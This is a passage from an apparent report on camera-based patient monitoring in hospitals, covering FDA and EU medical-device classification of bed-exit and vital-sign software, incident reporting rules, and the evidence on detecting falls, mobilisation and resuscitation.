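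Camera alerts could work better than older alarms because they can come earlier and ignore bed exits when a nurse is present. But they depend on the same busy staff to respond, so the trials of those alarms are a good reason not to assume a benefit.

### What regulators check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software that only schedules staff or documents their work generally falls outside this definition. Under-mattress alarms that signal when a patient tries to leave the bed are in class I, the FDA's lowest-risk category, and companies can usually sell them without prior review. A camera company may argue that its bed-exit alert does the same job, so the FDA may not have examined the alert's accuracy. The rules are stricter for software that measures pulse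 or breathing from video, which has had its own class II category since 2021. Companies must submit evidence to the FDA before selling it.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether a product counts as a medical device also depends on the purpose its maker states. The definition covers preventing disease and monitoring an injury, but does not mention preventing an injury. A company that sells a camera purely as a fall alarm can therefore argue that the camera is not a medical device. If software qualifies and informs diagnosis or treatment, it belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation must assess it before sale. A model that detects delirium would probably fall into this group. Makers of class I software declare for themselves that it meets the rules.

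These rules can apply before any patient's care changes. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that a silent trial in the United States normally requires the ethics board to decide whether the software is a medical device.

### How a hospital learns of failures

If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, US hospitals must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA publishes reports in a searchable database and announces recalls. In the European Union, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. The duties of hospital staff differ between countries. These rules apply only to products that are legally medical devices.

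Even when the rules apply, staff can easily overlook that a missed fall is a device failure. Nurses complete a fall report, and nobody may ask whether the camera should have sent an alert. After every fall, the hospital should check the alert log and the recording and classify the fall as having no alert, a late alert, an unanswered alert, or a location out of the camera's view. In Chuncheon, staff would have to save the recording within the one-day storage limit.

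The supplier may hear of a fault from another customer months before it affects this hospital, so the contract should require the supplier to report known failures, outages and software changes to every customer, whether or not the law does. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor clinical AI or withdraw it from use, so a hospital cannot simply copy an established routine.

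### Outcomes for mobilisation and resuscitation

No study appears to have tested whether automatic recognition of mobilisation or resuscitation improves patients' health. Published studies of these systems measure accuracy or look for associations, and no such system is in routine use on the scale of fall alerts.

For mobilisation, the system would have to change what staff do in a way that helps patients. The TEAM trial gave patients 12 more minutes of activity a day without increasing their days alive and out of hospital. A camera log that led staff to mobilise everyone more could therefore increase activity without benefiting patients. It might help if it identified patients who were getting less activity than their care plan specified, but nobody has tested this.

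The evidence for video review in resuscitation comes from people watching the recordings. Some hospitals improved teamwork or shortened pauses after introducing it, usually along with other changes. Automatic indexing would mainly save reviewers time. A hospital can measure this by having them review some recordings with the index and others without it, which takes a few dozen cases rather than hundreds of thousands of patient-days.
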